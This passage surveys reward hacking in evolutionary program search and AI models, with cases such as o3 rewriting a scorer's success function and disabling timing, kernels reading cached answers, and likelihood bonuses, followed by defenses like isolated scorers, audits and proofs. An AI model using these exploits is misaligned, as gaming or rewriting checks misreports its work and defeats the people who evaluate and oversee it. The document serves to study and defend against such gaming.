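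There are only finitely many programs below a given length, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to a real program search. The finite theorem guarantees that an unhackable score exists, but a designer would need to know how V ranks all the programs to recognize one. Neither theorem predicts how often gaming will occur. An excellent program with a low score makes a pair hackable just as a harmful program with a high score does, though a search is unlikely to find the excellent one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict.

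Whether a search does harm depends on which flaws in the scorer its candidates can exploit. A candidate can skip work that the scorer does not check, redefine an operation that the scorer uses, benefit from an arithmetic error, find the answers, get a high score by luck, or rewrite the scoring code.

### Work that the scorer does not check

GenProg, a software repair tool from 2009, made random edits to a faulty program and kept the versions that passed more tests. One faulty program was meant to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The purchasing office's scorer would have rejected this version because it also compares the output records with the input records. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues included the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital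 Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

A similar gap spoiled a much more elaborate search in 2026. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes programs that choose which parts of a long prompt a language model may drop from its working memory. In the final test, each program had to discard 88 per cent of the tokens, the word fragments that make up the prompt. The score was the model's performance on a set of tasks with what remained. The selection step of each program was supposed to end with this line:

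`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The code first reorders the positions of all the tokens so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, then keeps only those k with the slice `[-k:]`. During the search, the language model that wrote the edits removed the slice, so the function returned every position and the program discarded no tokens. The evaluator never compared the number of tokens kept with the number allowed.

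Two of the four runs ended with programs that scored 95.6, which made the researchers suspicious because it was so close to the 95.7 scored without compression. After they restored the missing slice, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. A policy from one of their earlier searches scored 84.6 on the same test. The missing slice looks like an ordinary mistake, which a search can reward as readily as a deliberate trick.

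Scores for speed or balance are especially easy to exploit, because both improve when there is less work to do. In transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues found that the best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of the 300 transactions. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a search had to spread work evenly across a large language model's many sub-networks, called experts. It achieved a high balance score by giving 97 per cent of the experts no weight.

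### Redefined operations and arithmetic errors

A scorer can check the right condition and still get the wrong answer if the candidate program can redefine an operation that the check uses. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but one participant reported that it had created a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length".

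Python makes such a trick easy because its built-in function `len(x)` calls a method of x to get the length. Suppose an evaluator uses `len` to award one point for each item in a list. A candidate can return its own type of list, with a length method that always returns one million, and score a million points for three items without changing the evaluator's code.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, describes a similar case involving OpenAI's model o3. The scorer checked whether o3's result equaled the correct one, and speed also counted. o3's program returned an object that had the right shape and data type but stored only one number, and it defined equality for that object so that it equaled anything. The program passed the check in almost no time because it had computed nothing.

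Programs can also exploit the limited size and precision with which computers store numbers. Lehman and colleagues recount a 1990s experiment by Robert Feldt, who evolved controllers for the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. A good controller keeps the force on the aircraft low. The search found controllers that applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero. These controllers got a perfect score, though in reality they would have killed the pilot.

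A related error affects verifiers that check a condition only at separate points, such as the ones AlphaEvolve exploited. Georgiev and colleagues give positivity as an example. Suppose a function must be at least zero everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere between them, so the verifier will accept it if it allows a small tolerance for rounding.

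### Answers within reach

Some scoring procedures give candidates data that lets them score well without solving the problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a function that ranks singularities, the points where a geometric shape is not smooth. Mathematicians try to repair a singularity by repeatedly applying an operation called a blow-up, and a useful rank would fall as the singularity improves. Each blow-up also adds a new piece to the shape, called an exceptional divisor, and the data available to the candidates included the number of these pieces so far. A function that returns minus this number falls at every step, even if the singularity does not improve. Some of the first runs produced functions that relied on this kind of signal.

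Physical surroundings can also supply an answer. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2002 paper about an evolved circuit that was meant to contain its own oscillator but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

The best-known commercial case came in February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system for writing CUDA kernels, programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics processors. It claimed its kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. Outside programmers tested one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up and found it was about three times slower than the original.

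By their account, the scorer had computed the correct result first and left it in memory. When the kernel allocated memory for its output, it received the same block and returned what was already there. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and said it would revise its results.

METR saw o3 do something similar more openly, again on a task to write a fast kernel. o3's code searched the running functions for the correct result, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the measured time was close to zero.

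### Lucky scores and rewritten scorers

A searcher can exploit noise in a score by resubmitting the same work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of language models. Each agent wrote a training program, a separate evaluator scored the resulting model on safety benchmarks, and a leaderboard ranked the methods. Some agents resubmitted a method unchanged, which one of them called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This is a deliberate use of the optimizer's curse, since the best of ten such submissions would on average score 1.54 standard deviations of the noise above the method's true level.

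A candidate has the most control over its score when it can access the scoring code or its data. In another GenProg case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, the scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the scorer gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

o3 took over a scorer in a task about programming contests. The scoring program called a function that ran each solution and reported whether it had succeeded. o3's code replaced this function with one that always reported success. The first replacement didn't work, because the scorer expected a function that runs asynchronously, so o3 rewrote it in that form. It then submitted the same trivial program for every problem and got an accuracy of 100 per cent.

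A program can exploit its score even when it controls only part of the scoring procedure. Cloudcast, the data-transfer task from the comparison of search methods, calculates the cost of each plan from network data that the candidate itself submits. Oved and colleagues found plans that delivered all the data but understated the prices, so the scorer calculated only a fraction of the true cost. Running these programs again gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the original network revealed the error. In *Progress over Points* (2025), candidates that trained a small language model changed the formula for measuring its error, so the evaluator now uses its own formula. Probabilistic programs that report their own likelihood could misreport it in a similar way.

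### Measured rates

METR treats o3's cheating in its tests as evidence of what the model's training, an earlier program search, had rewarded. The tests themselves did not select among programs, and o3 received no reward for its scores.

An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of problems in AI research and development, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, METR found cheating in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring function, and adds that those tasks may also be harder.

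The detection methods also differed. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs and people reviewed them. On RE-Bench, people started with implausibly high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. This reading turned up many failed attempts to cheat, so some of the 43-fold difference may come from closer reading. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an older Claude model, it found five cases in total, only two of which were detected by both methods.

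By June 2026, an estimate of a model's ability could depend mainly on how testers counted cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

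| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it published no percentage. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

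Chen and colleagues found a much lower rate of cheating among their automated researchers, and excluded 39 of 1,601 submitted methods (2.4 per cent) for it. Of these, 26 were unchanged resubmissions, 10 used training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and 8 included attempts to mislead the AI reviewer that approved the code; some fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well.

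This rate is low partly because the agents never saw the test examples and a separate program did the scoring, which made it harder to copy answers or rewrite the scorer. It was still easy to submit the same method twice. The 2.4 per cent also includes only the cases that monitoring caught. An automated monitor flagged suspicious work, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, confirmed it. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

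The audit by Oved and colleagues used the same search methods and language model for every task, so its results show how much depends on the scorer. In 22 of 120 runs on a task about scheduling requests to a language model, the best program failed a check on how much of the work it had done. The scorer for that task would accept a program that answered 2 per cent of requests. On transaction scheduling, the best program failed in 3 of 120 runs. There were no failures on the two geometry tasks, where the scorer validates the output itself.

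### How one exploit takes over a population

An evolutionary search favours high scorers as parents, and most edits to a program leave its exploit intact. Suppose a search replaces its whole population each generation. Let an exploit make a program w times as likely to become a parent, and let a share h of its offspring inherit the exploit. If x is the exploit's share of the population, its share in the next generation is

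x_new = h·w·x / (1 + (w − 1)·x)

While the exploit is rare, its share of the population grows by a factor of about hw per generation. With w = 5 and h = 0.8, an exploit that starts in one of 1,000 programs spreads to 43 per cent of the population after five generations and levels off at 75 per cent.

Real searches keep archives and are less tidy, but the worst transaction-scheduling run looks similar. More than a third of its candidates had the exploit's score, and the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that once an exploiting program dominates parent selection, the rest of the search is effectively meaningless.

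When a search picks parents in proportion to their scores, an exploit dies out if the share of offspring that inherit it, multiplied by its score relative to other programs, is less than 1. An exploit that adds only 5 per cent to the score therefore survives only if more than about 95 per cent of offspring inherit it. But a search that always keeps the highest-scoring program will keep an exploit however small its lead. In a later run of the cache-eviction search, the best program at iteration 1,073 scored 90.7 and discarded tokens as it should. At iteration 1,264, it was replaced by a program that scored 95.6 and had again lost the `[-k:]` slice. This time, comments in the file marked the section containing the slice as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the marking or mention it to the language model.

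Choosing the best of several runs makes a rare exploit more likely to be selected. If each run has a 1 in 40 chance of ending with an exploit that outscores every honest program (an estimate based on 3 out of 120), the best of 40 runs will be an exploit 64 per cent of the time. One evolutionary method, AdaEvolve, initially seemed to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling on transaction scheduling. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, the ratio was 1.02.

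### Do more capable searchers exploit more?

There is some evidence that more capable systems exploit their scores more. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt designed faulty rewards for nine reinforcement-learning settings. Skalse and colleagues note that training led to reward hacking in five of them. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward rose at first, then suddenly collapsed while the faulty reward kept rising. In 2025, METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, though it had not measured this across models. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating fits this pattern.

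*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that reward hacking was a particular problem for the smaller models in its early experiments with training on machine-learning tasks. Their reward on difficult tasks soon levelled off at a very low value. Some of them randomly shuffled the sample submission that comes with a task and handed it in. This probably helps only while a model cannot do the task, because a worthless but valid answer then scores higher than a failed attempt. A better model would score higher by doing the task properly.

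It is unclear whether changing the language model in an evolutionary search makes exploits rarer. When Oved and colleagues repeated transaction scheduling with gemini-2.5-flash instead of gpt-5-mini, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. This could easily be chance, because three exploits distributed at random among all 238 runs would all fall in the gpt-5-mini runs about one time in eight. Gemini-2.5-flash also produced three winning Cloudcast programs that misstated their prices.

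Reward hacking can also depend on how much code a searcher may change. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that it became significantly more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. GenProg deleted the answer files using only random edits and selection, with no understanding of its scorer. But greater ability widens the range of exploits, since random edits would hardly ever produce a working asynchronous replacement for a scoring function.

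A model may cheat even when it understands the task. METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans and asked whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference to how often it planned to. METR also paid people to do its tasks and rewarded them for high scores, but it knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw them do so.

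## Making the scorer harder to exploit

Researchers have followed one exploit from its appearance in training to a proof that rules it out. It involves probabilistic programs, which describe how data might have arisen, for example from a coin of unknown bias or from a straight line plus noise. Such a program is usually scored by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data. The scorer gets the likelihood by running the program, so the program can score high by reporting a false value. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) call this likelihood hacking in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*.

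### Probabilities that do not sum to 1

A probabilistic program keeps a running total of its log-likelihood. A `sample` instruction draws an unknown quantity, such as the coin's bias. An `observe` instruction compares a data point with a distribution and adds the logarithm of its probability to the total. A `score` instruction adds any number the programmer chooses. Averaging over the random draws gives Z(y), the likelihood that the program reports for a data set y. In an honest program these numbers are probabilities, so

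sum of Z(y) over all possible data sets y = 1

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Karwowski and colleagues count a program as likelihood hacking if the equation fails for even one setting of its input parameters, because a search could steer towards that setting.

The main experiment used three binary observations, like three coin tosses. There are only 2³ = 8 possible data sets, so it is easy to check whether a program's probabilities sum to 1. A program that assumes a fair coin gives each data set a probability of 1/8. A program that first draws the coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1 gives 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails and 1/12 to each of the other six. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, a valid log-likelihood here is never above 0, and any program that reports a positive one must be exploiting the scorer.

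Suppose the fair-coin program also uses `score` to add a bonus of 10. It now assigns e¹⁰/8 ≈ 2,753 to every data set, and these values sum to about 22,026. Its log-likelihood rises from −2.08 to 7.92, though it predicts the tosses no better than before.

Counting the data twice also makes the sum differ from 1, but here it lowers the score. Each data set gets 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, the sum falls to 1/8, and the log-likelihood drops to −4.16. This still meets the definition of likelihood hacking, but a search would discard the program. Double counting can raise the score with continuous measurements, because a probability density can be greater than 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, which double counting raises to about 16. The integral over all possible values is then 2.8 instead of 1.

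A program can also hack the score without a positive log-likelihood. If it reads the three tosses before predicting them, it can give probability 1 to whatever came up. Its log-likelihood is then 0 on all eight data sets, and its probabilities sum to 8. A program that doesn't read the tosses first can reach 0 on only one of the eight. During training, a language model wrote a program like this, which calculated the coin's bias from the tosses it was supposed to predict.

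### How quickly training found the exploits

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to write such programs in the Python library PyMC. At each step the model wrote 800 programs for new coin tosses, and reinforcement learning favoured those that reported the highest likelihoods. They ran the training twice, for 29 and 28 steps. Every five steps, they ran five to ten of the programs on all eight data sets to check the sum, allowing for small estimation errors.

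By step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run failed this test. The highest rewards in the two runs were between +7 and +20 nats, and the researchers had capped rewards at +20 to keep training stable. Every program that scored above 3 nats used `pm.Potential`, PyMC's version of the `score` instruction. One added a constant of 9.21, which multiplies every likelihood by about 10,000. Others had a bonus labelled "regularisation" or "smoothness", which are names for ordinary modelling techniques.

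The exploits appeared early but stayed rare. Only 106 of the 34,564 valid programs had a positive reward. One program in the first batch scored +7.62, before training had changed the model. The model's instructions listed `pm.Potential` among the allowed constructs, and it appeared in 4.6 per cent of valid programs in one run and 3.6 per cent in the other. For comparison, a rough classifier flagged exploits in 0.8 per cent of programs by seven untrained models, which did not include the model the researchers trained.

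In a further experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs to fit straight lines in Stan, a language for statistical models. One program scored 1,842, compared with an average of about −3. It added the squared gaps between its predictions and the data to the log-likelihood, so a worse fit gave a higher score. The model never learned to produce such programs reliably and instead converged on a small set of ordinary ones. By the end, only about 5 per cent of its outputs were distinct. One of its prompts included an example that scored the same data twice, so the model did not have to discover double-counting by itself.

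Fresh test data would not have exposed the programs that added a constant, since their bonus is the same for every data set.

### A language that rules out the exploit

Checking the sum directly takes eight evaluations for three tosses but more than a million for 20. Karwowski and colleagues therefore restricted the language so that nobody has to check it. They removed three freedoms:

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, in an `observe` instruction. After that, the value becomes an ordinary variable that the program may reuse.
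2. The `score` instruction is forbidden.
3. A program may not add two densities together, since the result would integrate to 2. It may still mix them with weights that add up to 1.

Their theorem states that every program in the restricted language satisfies the equation exactly, for every setting of its parameters. The proof shows that each basic instruction satisfies it and that each way of combining instructions preserves it. For two data points, a program observes y₁ under a distribution q(y₁), then observes y₂ under a distribution q(y₂ | y₁), which may depend on y₁. Summing over y₂ first gives

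Σ Σ q(y₁) q(y₂ | y₁) = Σ q(y₁) × 1 = 1

The inner sum is 1 because q(y₂ | y₁) is a proper distribution for each value of y₁. If the program could read y₂ before observing it, the distribution could change with y₂ and the inner sum might not be 1. A bonus from `score` would multiply the terms, and an added density would double them. If a program chooses between two branches at random, both must observe the same data, so the total is a weighted average of 1 and 1, which is still 1.

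This connects the score to the goal. Suppose the data really come from a distribution h, and an honest program predicts them with a distribution q. Its average score on fresh data is then

mean log-likelihood = a constant that depends only on h − KL(h ‖ q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The program with the highest average score is the one whose predictions are closest to the true distribution. A constant bonus breaks this link because it raises the left-hand side and leaves the predictions unchanged.

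The theorem is about an idealized language with exact real numbers and no recursion. It does not cover numerical overflow, like the error that gave Feldt's brake controllers a perfect score, or faults in the algorithm that estimates the likelihood.

### Testing the checkers and counting the cost

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers to apply the rules to real languages. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before the scorer runs it and rejects bonus terms, custom densities and models that do not observe the data supplied. The researchers do not think SafePyMC can ever be complete, because Python lets a program alter its own objects while it runs. SafeStan analyses Stan code without running it and follows the theorem's conditions more closely.

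SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted one honest program. The test was small, and it was narrow because the researchers picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, where `pm.Potential` was the main trick. One honest program is also too few to estimate how often the checker rejects good work. On a larger collection of 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had a positive reward. The researchers audited 108 of these, found evidence of hacking in 86 and could not determine whether the other 22 were hacks.

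They also penalized suspicious programs during training. In six runs without a penalty, 11 of 961 sampled programs failed the exhaustive check of the sum, compared with none of 638 in three runs with a penalty. Of those 638 programs, 420 came from training in which another language model, GPT-5.2, judged each program, and 218 came from training with a static checker, a lightweight version of SafeStan. At the unpenalized rate, 218 programs would contain only 2.5 failures on average, so finding none is weak evidence that the static checker works on its own. The checker also produced false alarms. It penalized eight programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`.

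The restrictions forbid some legitimate techniques, such as using a `score` term to encode an expert's knowledge. To measure the effect of these restrictions, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 existing Stan models and had a language model try to translate them into the safe language. The language model classified 315 as needing no change and 406 as needing only a mechanical one, together 62 per cent of the collection. The researchers ran both versions of these models to confirm that the results matched.

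The most common obstacle was an improper prior, a starting assumption whose probabilities do not have a finite total. It occurred in 164 of the remaining models. A modeller can usually replace it with a very wide proper prior. The researchers estimate that making this change and adding a built-in instruction for mixtures would raise the share to 79.5 per cent. Many of the other models contain specialized likelihoods, such as those for survival times that a study did not observe to the end.

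### Checking the output

Most searches evolve ordinary Python, which has no comparable theorem, so developers have to block each route to a false score separately. Many of the exploits already seen worked because the scorer never checked that the program had done all the work. Counting the tokens kept would have caught the faulty cache-eviction programs, and counting the transactions in the schedule would have caught the scheduler that left out most of them.

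*Let the Barbarians In* argues that such checks are easy to write for computer systems. A scorer can check whether a load balancer has assigned every task, or whether a router has forwarded every packet. In the paper's case studies, a policy for renting cheap computers was valid only if every job met its deadline, and a program that reordered a table had to keep all its rows and fields. But a developer can still forget to write a check, and the search framework may not enforce one. OpenEvolve has no built-in correctness requirement, while ShinkaEvolve builds new candidates only from programs that passed the user's correctness test.

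A scorer can reject an invalid output or subtract a penalty from its score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve's customers, warns that a program may still score higher by breaking a rule, even after the penalty. Suppose each dropped transaction adds 5 points to a schedule's score but incurs a penalty of w points. If w is below 5, the search will favour programs that drop transactions. Google recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, stating in the prompt that solutions that break the rule are invalid whatever their score.

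Rejecting invalid candidates avoids the need to choose w, but it gives no credit to candidates that are almost valid. Bhan and colleagues addressed this in their search for grids by giving partial credit for a second grid, which was too small to outweigh a single extra 1 in a valid grid.

Weighted scores create a similar problem, because a search may raise one part of the score and neglect the rest. Google suggests lowering the weight of that part and expects this to take two or three trial runs. The table-reordering task in *Let the Barbarians In* used

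score = 0.95 × (share of text reused from the previous row) + 0.05 / (1 + running time)

Speed can add at most 0.05 to a program's score, so a program that does nothing can gain no more than that by running fast. The other 0.95 depends on how well the program orders the table.

### Keeping candidates away from the scorer

An output check is useless if the candidate can change it. The purchasing office's comparison function failed this way, as did the scorers that o3 rewrote. An isolated scorer runs each candidate in a separate process that cannot access the scorer's files or memory, and it accepts only plain data, such as numbers and text, from that process. A custom list with a false length, or an object that equals everything, then never reaches the check. The candidate must also be unable to read the correct answers while it runs, or it may copy them, as Sakana AI's kernels did.

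Google Cloud advises customers to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see. This makes it harder for the model to write code aimed at a particular flaw, but it does not isolate the scorer's files from the candidate program, so random edits like GenProg's can still delete the answer files. Even isolation does not help when the candidate supplies the numbers that the scorer uses, as in the Cloudcast task or a probabilistic program with a bonus term. In those cases the scorer has to use its own copy of the data or its own formula.

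Restricting which code may change protects the parts of a program that enforce the rules. Google recommends comparing each candidate with the original to check that nothing outside the marked block has changed. This check would have stopped the cache-eviction search from removing the `[-k:]` slice. *Let the Barbarians In* also recommends restricting edits, and found that its routing search worked best when it exposed little more than the function to improve and a few helpers. The narrower interface was meant to keep the model from wasting effort on irrelevant details, but it also leaves fewer places for an exploit.

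Google also suggests scanning the code for Python features such as `os`, `inspect`, `eval` and `setattr`, and giving no score to a program that uses them. This blocks direct ways to delete files or search running functions for the answer. But the scan stops only exploits that its designers thought of. A program can still make the list with a false length, which needs only an ordinary Python class.

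### Repeating runs and timing them

A scorer can catch programs that guess by running each program twice on the same input and comparing the outputs. If a program picks one of two answers at random, two runs will agree half the time, but ten runs will all agree only 1 time in 512. This test can also reject good programs. The best published method for scheduling transactions, which served as a benchmark in *Let the Barbarians In*, starts with a random transaction and samples candidates at random for each later place. It would fail the test unless the scorer fixed its random seed.

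Google recommends fixed seeds for the evaluation too. Resubmitting an unchanged method, as some of the automated researchers did, then gives the same score every time. However, the search can adapt to the cases that the fixed seed produces, so Google also recommends testing the winner on held-out data, which played no part in the search. Neither measure detects an exploit that works on every input.

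A very short running time is another warning sign, because a program that finishes in microseconds may have stored the answer. But the size of a speed-up doesn't show whether it is real. The 150-fold gain reported for Sakana AI's kernel was false, while a load balancer in *Let the Barbarians In* went from 693 milliseconds to 1.51, more than 450 times faster, and spread the work as evenly as before. Confirming that a program still did the work requires checking its output. The timer must also be outside the candidate's control, because a program can tamper with it, as o3's did.

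Google's page reports no measurements of how well any of these techniques work.

### Auditing candidates before they become parents

An exploit that passes the automatic checks may still be obvious to someone who reads the code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tested a system called Vesper, in which a second AI agent reads each candidate program after scoring. If this auditor decides that a program exploits the scorer, it cannot become a parent.

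The timing matters because programs pass exploits on to their offspring. In the earlier example, an exploit's share grew about fourfold per generation while it was rare. If an auditor catches a fraction d of the exploiting programs, the growth factor falls to 4 × (1 − d), so the exploit dies out only if d is above 75 per cent. This assumes that the auditor has a separate chance of catching each copy. In practice, if a program evades the auditor, its offspring will often evade it too, and the search may come to favour programs that the auditor misjudges.

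Vesper's test task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each run could use up to 40 million tokens, and the auditor was always the smaller of the two models.

| Model that wrote the programs | Audit | Candidates per run | Flagged per run | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
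| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

The auditor flagged about 8 per cent of the stronger model's programs and none of the weaker model's. When the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, it flagged 17 per cent of the stronger model's programs and again none of the weaker model's. This agrees with other evidence that more capable models exploit their scores more, though the comparison covers only two models on one task.

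The paper claims that auditing improved the stronger model's result, but its table shows the same best score with and without the audit. The unaudited runs had produced scores above 10 billion, which the researchers removed by discarding everything above 3. They could have set the limit lower, because the circles' total area cannot exceed 1 and so the sum of the 26 radii cannot exceed √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. A one-line test for impossible scores thus led to the same best score as an auditor that read every program. But such a test cannot catch a false score below the limit, and many tasks have no known maximum.

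The task may also have been too easy to show a benefit, since AlphaEvolve had already reached 2.6358. With the stronger model, auditing left enough tokens for only three quarters as many candidates. Each setting had just two runs, and the paper does not report how many flagged programs were real exploits or how many exploits the auditor missed.

### Proving that the winner meets its specification

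A formal proof can replace an auditor's opinion with a mechanical check. The developers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do for every permitted input. The search then has to supply both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This check requires no sampling or judgment, although finding the proof may take a lot of work.

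The purchasing office could require a proof that, for every list of bids, the output contains exactly the same records as the input and no bid costs more than the one after it. No valid proof exists for the candidate that replaced the comparison function and returned each list unchanged. The routine that overwrites the cheapest bid can't be proved correct either, even though it goes wrong on only one list in 3.6 million, because a single counterexample makes the statement false. The function that is negative only between the verifier's test points would fail for the same reason if the specification covered every point.

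The safe probabilistic language also relies on a proof, but a single theorem covers every program that passes the checker, so candidates need no proofs of their own. In exchange, the language loses some expressive power. Proving candidates separately lets a search use all of an ordinary language, but each candidate that needs the guarantee must have its own proof. A search can reduce this work by testing most candidates in the usual way and requiring a proof only for the winner. If no proof is found, the winner may still be correct, because a proof could exist that the search missed.

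A proof checker must be isolated from the search, like any other scorer, because a search that can edit the specification can replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. Lean also lets users declare extra axioms or mark a step as unfinished, so the scorer must reject any proof that depends on either without permission. The wording of the specification can also leave a loophole. For example, a program that never finishes satisfies the specification "If the program finishes, its output is in order."

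A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification omits a requirement. GenProg's program that always returned an empty list meets the requirement that the output be sorted. The routine that puts Alder first among equal bids meets even the office's fuller specification, because that specification doesn't mention ties. Requiring equal bids to stay in the order they arrived would rule out the routine, but someone has to think of adding that requirement.

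The specification may also describe the wrong object. Suppose the designers of the aircraft brakes had asked for a proof that the force recorded by the simulator stays below a limit. The evolved controllers would have met that specification, because the simulator recorded their excessive force as zero. To specify the force on a real aircraft, the designers would need a mathematical model of the aircraft and its brakes, and only measurements can show whether that model is accurate.

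## Why rare failures survive testing

A proof covers every permitted input, but most searches have to score a program on a sample of inputs. The program with the best average score may fail disastrously on an input that the sample did not include. This can happen even if the scorer draws inputs from the same distribution as real use, judges every output correctly and has no flaw to exploit.

### The chance of passing every test

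If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes N independent random tests with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

A program that fails on 1 input in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests and a 13.5 per cent chance of passing 20,000. In a million uses, it fails about 100 times.

Suppose a program is right on 99.99 per cent of inputs and passes every test. Its perfect score overstates its accuracy by only 0.0001. But if each correct output is worth 1 unit to the users and each failure loses them a million, the program's average value is about −99 units per use. Adding a penalty for failures to the score wouldn't change this program's result, because the penalty applies only when a failure occurs during testing.

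A clean record still puts a limit on the failure rate. If a program passes N random tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 3/N of inputs. This is called the rule of three. A program with failure rate p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. For a routine that passes the purchasing office's 1,000 random lists, the limit at that confidence is about 3 wrong lists in 1,000. On a national platform that sorts 40 million lists a day, that could still mean up to about 120,000 wrong lists a day.

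The more harm a failure would do, the more tests are needed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a maker of self-driving cars for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 million test miles without a crash.

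They also give a general bound for losses between 0 and a. With probability 1 − δ, the true average loss exceeds the measured one by less than ε if the number of tests is at least

n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For losses of at most 1, about 15,000 tests give a margin of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If a single loss can reach 1,000, the same formula requires 15 billion tests. The formula uses only the range of the losses, so fewer tests may be enough in some cases.

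### Testing a million candidates

The rule of three applies to a program chosen before anyone draws the tests. A search chooses the program because it did well on them. Suppose a million candidates include 1,000 flawless programs, and each of the other 999,000 fails on 1 input in 10,000. If all of them face the same random tests, the results on average are:

| Number of tests | Faulty programs with a perfect score | Flawless share of perfect scorers |
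|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 904,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 10,000 | 367,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 30,000 | 49,700 | 2 per cent |
| 100,000 | 45 | 96 per cent |
| 168,000 | 0.05 | over 99.99 per cent |

If a program chosen in advance passes all 30,000 tests, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than 1 input in 10,000. But 98 per cent of the programs with perfect scores are faulty.

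The last row comes from a general formula. A program with a failure rate above ε passes N tests with probability less than exp(−εN). The chance that at least one of M such programs passes is at most the sum of their separate chances, M × exp(−εN). This step is called the union bound, and it holds even though the programs share their tests. To keep the total below δ, the search needs

N ≥ ln(M/δ) / ε

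For a million candidates, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 168,000 tests, compared with 30,000 for a single program.

The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of M, so running enough of them is sometimes practical even for an enormous search. Covering all 2 × 10⁹⁶ programs of 40 characters takes about 2.2 million tests. However, M must count every program the search might have returned, not just those it generated. An evolutionary search chooses new candidates partly by how earlier ones scored, so different tests would have led it to different programs.

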